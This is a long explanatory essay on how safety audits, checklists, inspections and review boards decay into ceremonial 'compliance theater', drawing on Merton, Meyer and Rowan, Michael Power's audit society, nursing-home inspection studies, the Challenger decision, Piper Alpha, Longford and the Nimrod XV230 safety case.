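# When safety oversight becomes a ritual: audits, checklists and review boards as compliance theater

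## What separates living oversight from ceremonial oversight?

Oversight means that people who do not carry out an activity check it and have some power to change or stop it. Aviation regulators oversee aircraft makers, inspectors oversee nursing homes, and several AI companies have set up boards and brought in outside assessors to oversee model development. Critics use the term "compliance theater" when people follow the procedure for such checks but find nothing out. Sociologists have written about the problem since the 1930s, mostly calling it ritualism or decoupling.

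The checks come in a few common forms. An audit compares records and practices with a stated standard and ends in a report or opinion. A checklist is a set of steps or conditions that a worker confirms one by one, and it counts as oversight only once someone else relies on it. A review board is a group that meets to approve, amend or refuse what others propose to do. An inspection is a visit to look at the thing itself, such as a kitchen, a ward or an engine. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

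### The fire-door log

In a hypothetical warehouse with one fire door, a rule requires the night guard to check every day that the door swings shut and that nothing blocks it, then sign a log. For the first few months the guard does this, and the door is always fine. By the second year the guard signs while walking past. One evening a delivery crew leaves the door wedged open with a pallet, and the guard keeps signing the log.

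Oversight is living if its result depends on the facts and can change what happens next. The log now fails the first test, because people sign it the same way whether the door is sound or wedged. That makes it ceremonial oversight, a check that people carry out according to procedure but that would give the same result whatever the facts were.

Suppose a more careful guard takes over and writes "wedged open" eleven nights running, and the sheets go into a binder that nobody opens. The entries now depend on the door's actual condition, but nobody acts on them. Whether the check is ceremonial depends on whether it includes the company's response. The guard is really inspecting the door, but the company is not exercising real oversight, because it responds the same way every night.

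The test of the log is whether it would have contained anything different on a night when the door was broken. This can be expressed as the probability of a signature when the door is broken divided by the probability of one when it works. A log can have consequences without passing this test. An insurer may renew the warehouse's policy because the log is signed, which matters to the owner, but the policy would also have been renewed with the pallet in place. A long clean record doesn't settle the question either, because seven hundred signatures for a working door look the same as seven hundred for a door no one has looked at.

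### Keeping the means and losing the goal

The theory usually starts with the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938), he argued that every society holds up certain goals and regulates the acceptable ways of pursuing them, and that individuals may accept or reject either. Conformists accept both. Those he called innovators keep the goal but drop the approved means, as a swindler does who wants to be rich. Ritualists give up on the goal but keep observing the rules. (People may also abandon both, or try to replace both.) Merton was mainly interested in crime in a country that prized wealth, and he spent little time on ritualism, though he named the bureaucrat as an example.

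Merton traced ritualism to an "extreme assimilation of institutional demands", so his ritualist is too obedient rather than lazy. His labels describe roles in particular situations, not personalities, so a guard who signs for a door check without looking may be scrupulous about the forklift keys. He also observed in a footnote that ritualists often keep up a story in which the procedure still serves its purpose, and that ritual has gone farthest when nobody bothers to tell the story. A guard who signs "so we know the door works" is therefore at an earlier stage than one who signs because there is a line to sign on.

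The guard differs from Merton's pure type in one respect. The rule required both looking and signing, but the guard stopped looking, which leaves no trace. The guard still signed, which maintained the audit trail, the records that an organisation produces so that others can check its work.

Merton described individuals, while Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why a whole organisation would maintain structures that do little. They distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, posts and written policies) from its daily work. They argued that much of this structure comes from outside the organisation, whereas earlier theorists had assumed that it exists to coordinate the work. Laws, professions and public opinion define what a responsible organisation looks like, and organisations that fit the definition gain legitimacy, funds and a better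 chance of survival, whether or not the structures they adopt are effective. Their examples include safety departments and No Smoking signs, which a company needs, enforced or not, to avoid charges of negligence.

General rules fit particular jobs badly, and enforcing them strictly would slow the work and put the misfit on record. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore loosen the tie between structure and work, which they called decoupling. Because inspection could expose the gap, organisations keep it to a minimum and turn what remains into ceremony. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government departments go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because that is more stable than looking closely. Meyer and Rowan expected this pattern where output is hard to judge, as in schools and research units. Safety work seems to belong in the same group, since its product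 is an accident that does not occur. However, Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical and ends with hypotheses for others to test, and they took no position on whether loosely coupled organisations do worse overall.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, reviewed the later research and distinguished two kinds of decoupling. The familiar kind is a gap between policy and practice, where people do not follow the rule. The other is a gap between means and ends, where people follow the rule but this does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell argue that the second kind has become more common and more consequential than the first, because demands for accountability now push organisations to do what their policies require even where nobody can trace how the activity leads to the result. They expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform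 themselves perpetually and divert resources from their core goals.

The second gap would appear in the warehouse if the guard inspected the door faithfully and the maintenance crew repaired every fault, but an electrician had run cables through the wall beside it and left a hole that smoke could pass through. Because the guard's sheet doesn't cover the wall, the log would be a live check on the door but a poor check on whether a fire will spread. So "the facts" in the definition of living oversight have to be facts about the danger. An observer who stands beside the guard for a week will catch the first kind of decoupling and miss the second.

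### Ritualism in nursing-home inspection

*Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007) applies Merton's idea to regulation, along with Michael Power's argument that an "audit society" invests too much in shallow rituals of verification. Its evidence comes from fieldwork on nursing homes and their inspectors in the United States, England and Australia, most of it done between the 1980s and the 2000s. The book defines regulatory ritualism as accepting the established means of securing regulatory goals while losing all focus on the goals. Its ten varieties include rule ritualism, which is writing a rule instead of solving the problem, and documentation ritualism, which is getting the documents right and the care wrong.

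Inspectors were as prone to ritual as the homes. American teams had to check around a thousand federal and state standards per home, more than anyone could. Even at their best, they pooled the problems they had noticed and searched for standards under which to cite them, and then the team leader ticked "met" beside all the other standards without reading them. One Chicago team saw dietary problems that looked too serious to examine properly in the time it had, so it rated every dietary standard in the home as met and left the matter until a dietician could come. Two weeks later the dietician rated many of the same standards as not met, but the first report had already gone to the federal government.

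Australian inspectors at the time had 31 broad standards and discussed the evidence on each. Different raters' total scores agreed very closely, with coefficients between 0.93 and 0.96 (1 is perfect agreement), while agreement among American inspectors was far lower. Braithwaite and colleagues concede that all of these studies had design flaws and none had a large sample. Raters can also agree without being accurate. Braithwaite and colleagues report that trained nurses in American homes could code residents' conditions consistently while working from records that care staff had falsified.

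Two studies show how far nursing home records could differ from the care residents received. Bates-Jensen and colleagues found in 2003 that charts recorded two-hourly repositioning for 95 per cent of residents at risk of pressure sores, while observation showed that staff were not moving 78 per cent of residents even every three hours. In the other study, researchers put an invisible fluorescent mark on the knots of physical restraints, which staff were supposed to untie at intervals. In most cases, staff had recorded a release but the mark showed that the knot had stayed tied. Some inspectors had made the same check with a felt pen in the 1980s. Other paperwork played no part in care. Care staff in one Chicago home could not see the care plans, and when an inspector asked what the plans were for, a nurse answered that they were there to show the state.

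### When the check drifts with the thing it checks

In all these cases somebody skipped something, but the American sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that nobody did so before the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle exploded seventy-three seconds after launch in January 1986, with seven people aboard, because the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its solid rocket boosters failed. The forecast the night before had been for 22°F (−5.5°C), according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Vaughan went through the documentary record for her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, and concluded that no one broke a rule or gambled with lives that they understood to be at risk, according to Psych Safety's practitioner's summary of the same title. Her account differs from a common explanation, that managers under schedule pressure knowingly overrode the engineers of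 Morton Thiokol, the boosters' manufacturer.

Vaughan's explanation is what she called the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal because no disaster has yet followed. O-ring problems appeared from the late 1970s. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers could not observe the rings in flight and learned their condition only when the shuttle came back. They would then find the cause of the problem and fix it, once with a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan told Times Higher Education that conduct outsiders see as deviant can become acceptable to insiders.

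NASA's reviews were meant to prevent this drift, but they contributed to it. Vaughan described a repeating cycle in which a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each round used the previous round's outcome as its standard, so even careful reviews could move NASA from a conservative limit in 1977 to a very risky one in 1986 without anyone there deciding to make that change. According to Astronomy magazine's account of her work, staff followed every prescribed procedure. By the night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had also shifted. Engineers warned about the cold but didn't have enough data to persuade managers that flying was unsafe.

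The same thing could happen at the warehouse even with an honest guard and an attentive manager. In the first year, the guard truthfully logs that the door needs a nudge to latch, and the manager looks at it and accepts that. In the second year, the guard truthfully logs that it needs a shove, which is only slightly worse than what the manager already accepted.

Vaughan studied a single case whose ending she knew, so her evidence supports only limited conclusions. Engineers also relax limits when experience shows they were too strict, and from the inside this must feel much like drift. An outsider might distinguish the two by checking whether anyone had decided in advance, without reference to the last decision, what finding would ground the fleet.

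### Ritual, fraud, capture and incompetence

A safety check can become an empty ritual without fraud, regulatory capture or incompetence, although people who discover an empty check tend to assume that someone was lying. Fraud requires a person who knows that the record is false and wants others to believe it. In regulatory capture, overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee. An incompetent checker looks in earnest but cannot recognise the fault. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence built up by ceremony is "in no way fraudulent", because participants assume good faith and often work hard behind the façade. Braithwaite and colleagues found American standards that inspectors in a given state never cited because they had forgotten the standards existed, and saw no captured or malevolent motive behind the omission.

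The gap between policy and practice can look the same from outside whether it comes from routine or deceit. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When the response arose locally, without coordination across the firm, it could be deliberate or unplanned. A rough way to tell ritual from fraud is to point out the pallet to the guard. A guard who had fallen into a routine will probably move it, whereas one who was lying already knew it was there.

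The failures also occur together, often at different points in one chain. An aide who records a release that never happened is committing a small fraud, and the nurse who conscientiously compiles the aide's entries into a quality report is performing a ritual. Braithwaite and colleagues followed an inspection of a nursing home in a large American city after a paramedic complained that two nurses had stood waiting for the ambulance while a patient in cardiac arrest died without resuscitation. The staff had no training in resuscitation. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance, and the previous administrator had run the home on a forged licence. An earlier round of enforcement had required the home to put goals into residents' care plans, and it had complied with goals such as smoking in the room only three days a week. The inspectors thought the home should probably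 close, but their response was weak because a nursing-home lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time over another enforcement action and they did not want to go through it again.

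## Why do audits and checklists turn into rituals?

Like the American nursing-home inspectors, many auditors are asked to do more checking than they can. Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics and a former financial auditor, built a general theory on that mismatch. His book *The Audit Society* (1999), first published in 1997, starts from the growth of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s. Medical, environmental, technology, teaching and value-for-money audits had joined financial ones. According to the political scientist Vernon Bogdanor's review in Times Higher Education, *In checking, we trust* (1997), Power gave three causes for this growth. Public budgets were tight, governments wanted a smaller public sector, and a reform movement known as New Public Management claimed to speak for taxpayers against professions that regulated themselves.

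### Checking the system instead of the work

In Power's argument, a government or funder wants assurance about something it cannot watch, such as the quality of teaching. Politicians often leave the aim vague, so nobody can say exactly what a good result would be, and sending inspectors into every classroom would cost too much. Auditors therefore examine the organisation's own system for monitoring itself, checking whether it has a policy, a responsible person, records and a yearly review. The organisation sees what the auditors look at and builds more of it. Its effectiveness is then, in a phrase Bogdanor quotes from Power's book, "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself".

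At the warehouse, this would begin with the insurer, which covers ten thousand warehouses and cannot send someone to check every fire door, so it asks each owner for a fire-safety management system. Its auditor correctly confirms that the warehouse keeps a door log and that a manager reviews it each month and initials the review, but the pallet is still in the doorway.

Power's main example, from his own profession, was Britain's research assessment exercise, which graded universities on their research. Academics responded by teaching less, writing more, and producing journal articles instead of books. Editing books, organising conferences and reviewing other people's work for publication lost their official value because no performance measure covered them. An audit of research quality therefore gave academics less reason to check one another's research through peer review.

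In a 1994 essay that preceded the book, Power also explained why failed audits do so little damage to auditing. The accounting historian Josephine Maltby, a critic of Power, sets out his reasoning in *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007). The public tends to assume that a clean audit rules out fraud or imminent collapse, while auditors promise much less. Auditors can charge fees that match the public's high expectations, and regulators can point to a level of assurance that nobody has provided. Outsiders rarely learn for certain whether an audit succeeded, so anxiety about control tends to produce demand for more audits.

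Checking systems is reasonable in itself, since no regulator can watch all the work it is responsible for. But it assumes that a good system produces good work, and people seldom test this assumption. In a session titled *should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, Comcare, an Australian workplace safety regulator, asked what evidence people rely on when they try to influence frontline work by regulating management systems.

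### How people come to want the audit trail

Power's book left open why people keep producing more material for auditors when audits distort their work so badly and they complain about them so much. Meyer and Rowan had expected organisations to keep inspection to a minimum. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019; journal version 2021), Power looked for the answer in the daily production of audit trails.

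Power describes two steps in producing an audit trail. People first make "primary traces", which are simplified, standardised records of single events, such as a tick, a score or a signed form. Staff then combine the traces into an account of how the whole organisation is performing, which others may compress further into a rating or a rank. Power says the people who make the traces feel both "push", which is resistance to records they find crude or at odds with their values, and "pull", which is the attraction of seeing their work confirmed in an official form that others treat as fact. He illustrates pull with the pleasure academics take in being cited, whatever they think of citation counts.

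He illustrates the model with a story he calls stylised but not entirely fictional. A chief executive emails a university researcher to say her work helped him change how his company is managed. She is proud of the email but does nothing with it. Later, her university has to report on the impact of its research outside academia.

In the first stage, push is strong and pull is weak. The researcher thinks the exercise is crude because research benefits society indirectly, including through teaching. Her dean pressures her, and she writes a case study based on the email. People at this stage comply because they must, and some fake or evade the requirement.

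In the second stage, the work becomes routine. A newly appointed "chief impact officer" helps her, outside evaluators give her case study the top score, and the dean, who says he shares her misgivings, receives a bonus. Colleagues start asking her for advice. She can still criticise the measure, but people in her position now want to improve it rather than abolish it. Continuing to oppose it would be tiring and might put their jobs at risk.

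By the third stage, she and the colleagues she advises are asking the users of their research for such emails and filing them for inspection, and nobody has to make them do it. Power argues that the habit also extends beyond the measure they learned it from. Even if the university scrapped impact reporting, its staff would still expect the next value it adopted, such as sustainability, to need records that someone can add up and check.

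Power names several conditions that speed up or slow down this process. People move through the stages faster if they make traces often and already rate hotels and restaurants privately. Blame has a stronger effect. After the US passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in response to the Enron and WorldCom collapses, companies and their advisers documented internal controls far beyond what the law required. Influential specialist staff, such as compliance officers, also promote the records they manage. A diversity officer who produces only an annual half-day training session may leave nothing more than attendance certificates.

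Whether making the record is part of the work also matters. Pilots accept the take-off checklist easily, partly because pilots normally design it. Ticking an item is part of controlling the aircraft and also leaves a trace for others to check. The warehouse guard, by contrast, can sign without touching the door. Power does not put it this way, but his example suggests that a record is more likely to differ from the facts when someone can produce it without doing the work.

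The model rests on theory and a constructed example, and Power doubts that repetition would entirely suppress people's critical judgement. Its most useful feature is that it doesn't depend on anyone being cynical. It explains how conscientious people come to produce more and more records, but not when those records stop matching what happened. Power also denies that audit trails are inherently harmful. He argues that a value such as sustainability or sound financial control has little influence on an organisation until somebody records it in some crude form, and that even the box-checking that followed Sarbanes-Oxley eventually made internal controls visible to the public.

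### Money, blame and attention

More ordinary pressures, including money, help to explain why people stop looking at the things their records describe. When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, an auditor who reports too much may lose the contract to one who reports less. Over time, lenient firms keep more of the clients, even if no one ever asks for a favour. Owen, Swift and colleagues (2000), in *The new social audits*, feared that consultants and managers would take control of audits of companies' social conduct and turn them into public relations. This doesn't always happen. Maltby points to a 1997 Ernst & Young audit, commissioned and paid for by Nike, that found lethal dangers to workers in a Vietnamese factory, though the public learned of the findings only through a leak. A later section describes a randomised experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat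 that tested what happens when the payment arrangements change.

Finding faults makes more work for an auditor, even one with no client to please. A finding needs evidence, a meeting, a written justification and a follow-up visit, and it may bring a lawyer. A clean report needs none of these. If the clean report is wrong, the fault may never cause harm, or may cause it years later, when several people share the blame. A purely selfish auditor would report a fault only if p × L is greater than c, where c is the trouble of reporting it, p is the chance that a missed fault is traced to the auditor, and L is the auditor's loss if it is. Suppose a finding takes two days of argument and one in two hundred missed faults is traced back. L would then have to be worse than four hundred days of trouble to make reporting worthwhile. Most inspectors are not so calculating, but those who went easy on the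 dangerous American nursing home had recently learned how much trouble a finding could bring.

A clean record also lowers attention. A checker who has found nothing for two years expects to find nothing, looks less closely and so finds less, which seems to confirm the expectation. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. They were not trained inspectors, and the task was artificial, but inspectors of well-run plants also search for things that are rarely there.

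Auditors also prefer evidence that another auditor could verify. They can easily count training certificates, but not the times a supervisor noticed that a job felt wrong. Managers have limited time and spend it on what auditors count, so the uncounted work shrinks without anyone deciding that it matters less.

Organisations add paperwork after accidents and seldom remove it. A manager has to show that something has changed, and a new form is visible and easy to introduce and defend. Removing the form later means taking responsibility if a similar accident follows, whereas keeping it takes each worker a few minutes. In *Safety clutter*, Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker (2018) use the title term for safety work that accumulates and persists without contributing to the safety of operations. They describe three types: duplication, where two documents do the same job; generalisation, where a rule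 is applied to tasks that do not need it; and over-specification, where a procedure prescribes more detail than the task requires. As paperwork accumulates, workers have less time for each form and fill them all in faster and with less thought, including the few that matter.

### Safety work and the safety of work

Rae and Provan (2019) generalise this point about paperwork in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They define safety work as the activities whose primary purpose is to manage safety, such as risk assessments, audits and toolbox talks, and the safety of work as the prevention of injury. An organisation can do more safety work without preventing more injuries, and they argue that safety work is "primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior". They accept that it may well prevent injuries, but hold that people also do it for other purposes, and that nobody can understand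 it without understanding those purposes.

They divide safety work into four kinds. Social safety work affirms that the organisation values safety, demonstrated safety work proves it to outsiders, administrative safety work establishes and follows rules, and physical safety work changes the workplace itself. Fitting a door-closer that pushes pallets aside would be physical safety work. Keeping the log is administrative safety work, and showing it to the insurer is demonstrated safety work. A hostile blog post, *smoke screen safety*, objects that safety is none of these things and means helping people tackle risk. Someone who agrees can still use the four kinds to classify how a safety department spends its time.

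In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety professionals at work. The professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative safety work, and found physical safety work difficult to do within their organisations. They often could not say what a given task was for. When their advice conflicted with line managers' objectives, the objectives came first. An ethnography cannot show how many injuries this prevented or failed to prevent, but it does suggest that a safety department can be busy all year and rarely change a piece of equipment.

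### Piper Alpha and Longford

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire killed 167 people on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum in the North Sea. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry and reported in 1990, concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a permit-to-work system to prevent this. Workers needed a written permit to open up equipment, and nobody was allowed to run the equipment again until the right people had signed the permit off. Cullen found that the crews routinely disregarded the written procedure. For example, they signed permits off without inspecting the job, and left them on a desk at the end of a shift instead of discussing them with the operators.

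Occidental's safety staff monitored the permits, and the company audited its safety arrangements, but neither the monitoring nor the audits alerted senior managers to these failings. Cullen thought the managers were too easily satisfied, because they took the absence of complaints as a sign that the system was working. They had reason to ask more questions, because a worker had died on the platform in September 1987 in an accident that exposed weaknesses in both the permits and the shift handovers. A government inspector visited in June 1988, less than two weeks before the disaster, and found little wrong. Cullen considered the inspection too superficial to be much of a test.

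Crews on Piper Alpha were breaking the procedure every day, so an auditor who followed permits round the platform for a night might well have noticed. The failure at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, was harder to see. On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger fractured at Esso's gas plant there, causing an explosion and fire that killed two workers and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks. The flow of warm oil through the exchanger had stopped, the steel had become cold and brittle, and it broke when the operators restarted the flow.

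In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins described an assessment of Esso's safety management system about six months before the Longford accident. A team from Esso's parent company, Exxon, reported that staff understood the system and used it widely, and it praised some of their practices. But Esso had planned and never carried out a study of the hazards in the site's oldest gas plant, where the accident happened, and the operators did not know that cold could make the steel dangerously brittle. When a similar episode of extreme cold occurred in August 1998, nobody entered it in the incident reporting system. The royal commission found the management system so complicated that looking after it had drawn attention away from what was happening in the plant.

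Hopkins also thought that Esso had focused on the wrong number, its rate of lost-time injuries. That rate mostly reflects slips, falls and strains, so a low one is almost no guide to the chance of an explosion. He advised being suspicious of an audit that brings only good news, since a large and complex plant always has something wrong with it.

Both cases show that a favourable audit can precede a disaster, but not how often this happens. Hopkins and Cullen investigated sites because they had exploded. Nobody held a comparable inquiry into the plants that received equally glowing reports and kept operating safely, or into those where an assessor found the missing hazard study in time. If nearly every plant gets a good report, we would expect a plant that explodes to have had one, even if audits neither improved nor reduced safety.

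### The case against the audit society

Power's critics made a similar complaint about his evidence. Maltby cites a study of public management in eight countries by Christopher Hood and colleagues (2004), which found that the role of audit had declined rather than grown dramatically. Hood and colleagues called Power's thesis "a textbook case of selection on the dependent variable", meaning that he had looked where auditing had exploded and concluded that it was exploding. According to Maltby, Power wrote in 2003 that researchers should concentrate on gathering evidence of negative consequences, and a search designed that way would be likely to find them.

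Critics have also questioned Power's definitions. Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit*, questioned what he meant by audit and auditability and his account of why auditing had grown, and they saw a more positive role for auditing than he did. Maltby, reading Power's 1994 essay, noticed that he had declared a definition unnecessary because the idea of audit mattered more than any particular practice. This let him treat a company's accounts, a hospital review and a school's check on its pupils' lunches as the same phenomenon. She also pointed out that some of the rules auditors enforce have plain uses, such as distinguishing electrical goods that could electrocute people from safe ones.

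Maltby's history also weakens Power's account of where auditing came from. Power described financial audit, born of investors' distrust of managers, as the model that then spread to the public sector. However, the English Exchequer had its own audit practices in the twelfth century, and historians have argued that accounting changed in administration before it changed in commerce. In the cotton companies of mid-nineteenth-century Oldham, ordinary shareholders audited the books themselves, and local newspapers printed the results. Those shareholders wanted the information and relied on it. Power's account largely leaves out a public that knows it would gain from better audits.

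Maltby ends by charging that complaints about audit from academics, doctors and civil servants amount to "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable". She is probably partly right, since patients and students have good reason to want professionals checked. But the motive behind a complaint doesn't settle whether it is correct, and Maltby offers no more evidence that audits generally work than Power did that they generally fail.

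In *The audit society – second thoughts*, Power (2000) agreed that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show the audit explosion was more than a British phenomenon. He added that the word "audit" might be losing importance, but that his arguments applied to other kinds of monitoring too. If a decline in auditing counts as a move to another kind of monitoring, however, it is hard to see what would refute the thesis. In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) wrote that the thesis needed adjusting for digital surveillance. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) named its main weaknesses as the focus on Britain, the selective sampling and the lack of a mechanism, and offered the audit-trail model as an answer. The model supplies a mechanism. It also helps a little with the sampling, because it predicts that audit trails should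 fail to take hold in settings with little blame, weak specialists and records that fit badly with the work, and researchers could look there. Evidence from outside Britain would still have to be gathered separately.

The narrower claims about organisations have held up better than the broad historical claim that a whole society has given itself over to empty checking. Auditors who examine a system of control can truthfully report that it is in good order while the work it covers is dangerous, as the Exxon team did at Longford. People also rearrange their work to suit what auditors can count, as academics did under the research assessment exercise. Neither claim implies that an audit must become a ritual. The Oldham shareholders had good reason to read the accounts they audited, because their own money was in the mills.

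## How did the Nimrod safety case pass an aircraft that was not safe?

The safety case for the Nimrod MR2, a Royal Air Force (RAF) maritime reconnaissance aircraft, described a fire detection and suppression system in a part of the fuselage that had neither. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote most of the case, a Ministry of Defence team accepted it, and QinetiQ signed it off as independent adviser. The work ended in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in flight in the same part of the fuselage.

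### The loss of XV230

On 2 September 2006 the Nimrod XV230 was on a routine mission over Helmand province in Afghanistan when it caught fire just after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. This was the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident since the Falklands War of 1982. Enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so a military Board of Inquiry relied largely on photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment.

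The Defence Secretary then appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to look into the wider causes. In the executive summary of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he traced the fire to design changes that manufacturers had made over about twenty years. A training company has reprinted the summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

The original design included a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another. This let the crew shut engines down and restart them in flight, according to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary. The duct was at around 400 degrees and ran through the bottom of a bay, close to fuel pipes. In about 1979 British Aerospace installed an extra air-conditioning unit that drew on the same duct, so the duct stayed hot throughout a flight. In about 1989 the company fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the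 air. When a tank overflowed during refuelling, fuel could escape through a relief valve just ahead of the bay, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in through the joints. Haddon-Cave thought this was the most likely source of the fuel, and a leaking pipe coupling the next most likely.

The Military Aviation Authority, the ministry's aviation regulator, judged in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that it was at least as likely as not that no part of XV230 had failed in the accident. On this account, the duct and the relief valve had both worked as designed, and the aircraft had been maintained and flown correctly. An inspector checking each part against its specification could therefore have passed all of them. To find the danger, someone had to consider the valve, the bay and the duct together, which is the purpose of a safety case.

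### What the case claimed about the aircraft

Work on the Nimrod's safety case had already begun when the ministry's regulations started requiring safety cases for military aircraft in September 2002. It took four years and, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, cost £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

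Several of the errors that the Military Aviation Authority later listed were factual. Besides the missing fire suppression, the safety case wrongly stated that the cross-feed duct was in use only while the engines were starting. It also relied on insulation to keep the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside, but the insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections. It did not identify the danger of the relief valve's position, although crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling and re-enter the fuselage further aft.

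The safety case also badly underestimated fuel leaks, putting the likelihood of a leak from a coupling at one in a million flying hours. Haddon-Cave found that there were 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight among operational aircraft by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, a leak a fortnight would require 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 aircraft flying continuously. The gap is smaller if the estimate was for each coupling, but the Authority still judged it far too optimistic.

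Nobody consulted the flight crews, who knew how long the duct stayed hot, or the maintainers, who knew how often couplings leaked. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that no operators or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's home base, had helped to write the case, and very few knew it existed. Those who did know would have had trouble reading it, because the full version could be opened only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

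### BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, which were meant to identify and assess the aircraft's hazards. Its reports left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and 30 per cent "Unclassified", with no risk category. For many of them, BAE only vaguely recommended further work. The cross-feed duct's fire hazard, H73, was both open and unclassified.

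BAE Systems handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open, which he said raised questions about the company's ethical culture. By the earlier distinctions, this was closer to deceit than to ritual. But the reports the company had delivered recorded the open hazards, so the concealment could work only on people who had not read them properly.

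The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team was responsible for supporting the aircraft and was BAE Systems' customer. It was supposed to manage the contract, involve the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the result. It gave the task to a relatively junior person with little supervision, did not read the reports carefully, did not follow its own safety management plan and did not appoint the adviser properly. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the work.

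In the third phase, the project team had to decide what to do about the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It could still have dealt properly with H73, but it classed the hazard as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. That classification removed the warning to later readers that work on the hazard remained to be done.

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was meant to provide independent advice, but it never established exactly what its role was. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical handover meeting, then signed off BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. This is a clear example of ceremonial oversight, because QinetiQ's approval could not have depended on what the reports said.

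On paper, the Nimrod had passed three separate checks. If each organisation, working carefully, missed a given fault one time in ten, three independent checks would all miss it only one time in a thousand. But if two of the organisations accepted the manufacturer's word, the fault would still get through one time in ten. The arrangement may even have been worse than a single check, because each participant could assume that somebody else had done the reading.

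### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave attributed much of this failure to an assumption, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They thought they were documenting what they already knew, and the work became a tick-box exercise.

Much of the Nimrod's long flying record did not bear on this hazard, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the heavy use over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq came later still. The Military Aviation Authority also lists three earlier losses, one of them a Nimrod whose crew had to ditch after electrical and mechanical failures punctured a fuel tank and started a fire they could not put out. Haddon-Cave described the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s, which had alarmed nobody, as normalization of deviance. He also thought the project team should have treated the rupture of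 a hot-air duct on another Nimrod, XV227, as a wake-up call when it happened in November 2004, while they were still working on the safety case.

People in the ministry also had other priorities. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the chapter of his Review on the organisational causes, Haddon-Cave described how, after the 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the organisation that supported RAF aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years while going through one reorganisation after another. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and let full airworthiness audits lapse. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but by 2004 their careers depended on controlling their budgets.

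An RAF airworthiness team examined the Nimrod fleet in 1998 and warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. It called for managers closely attuned to the threat to safe standards. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Engineers who were worried about the Challenger launch met a similar complaint, because they too lacked the data to prove their concern.

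Haddon-Cave held that these pressures partly explained, but did not excuse, the failures of the officers who ran the project team. The team's leader, George Baber, told him he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave criticised ten people: three from BAE Systems, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ, and two successive heads of defence logistics.

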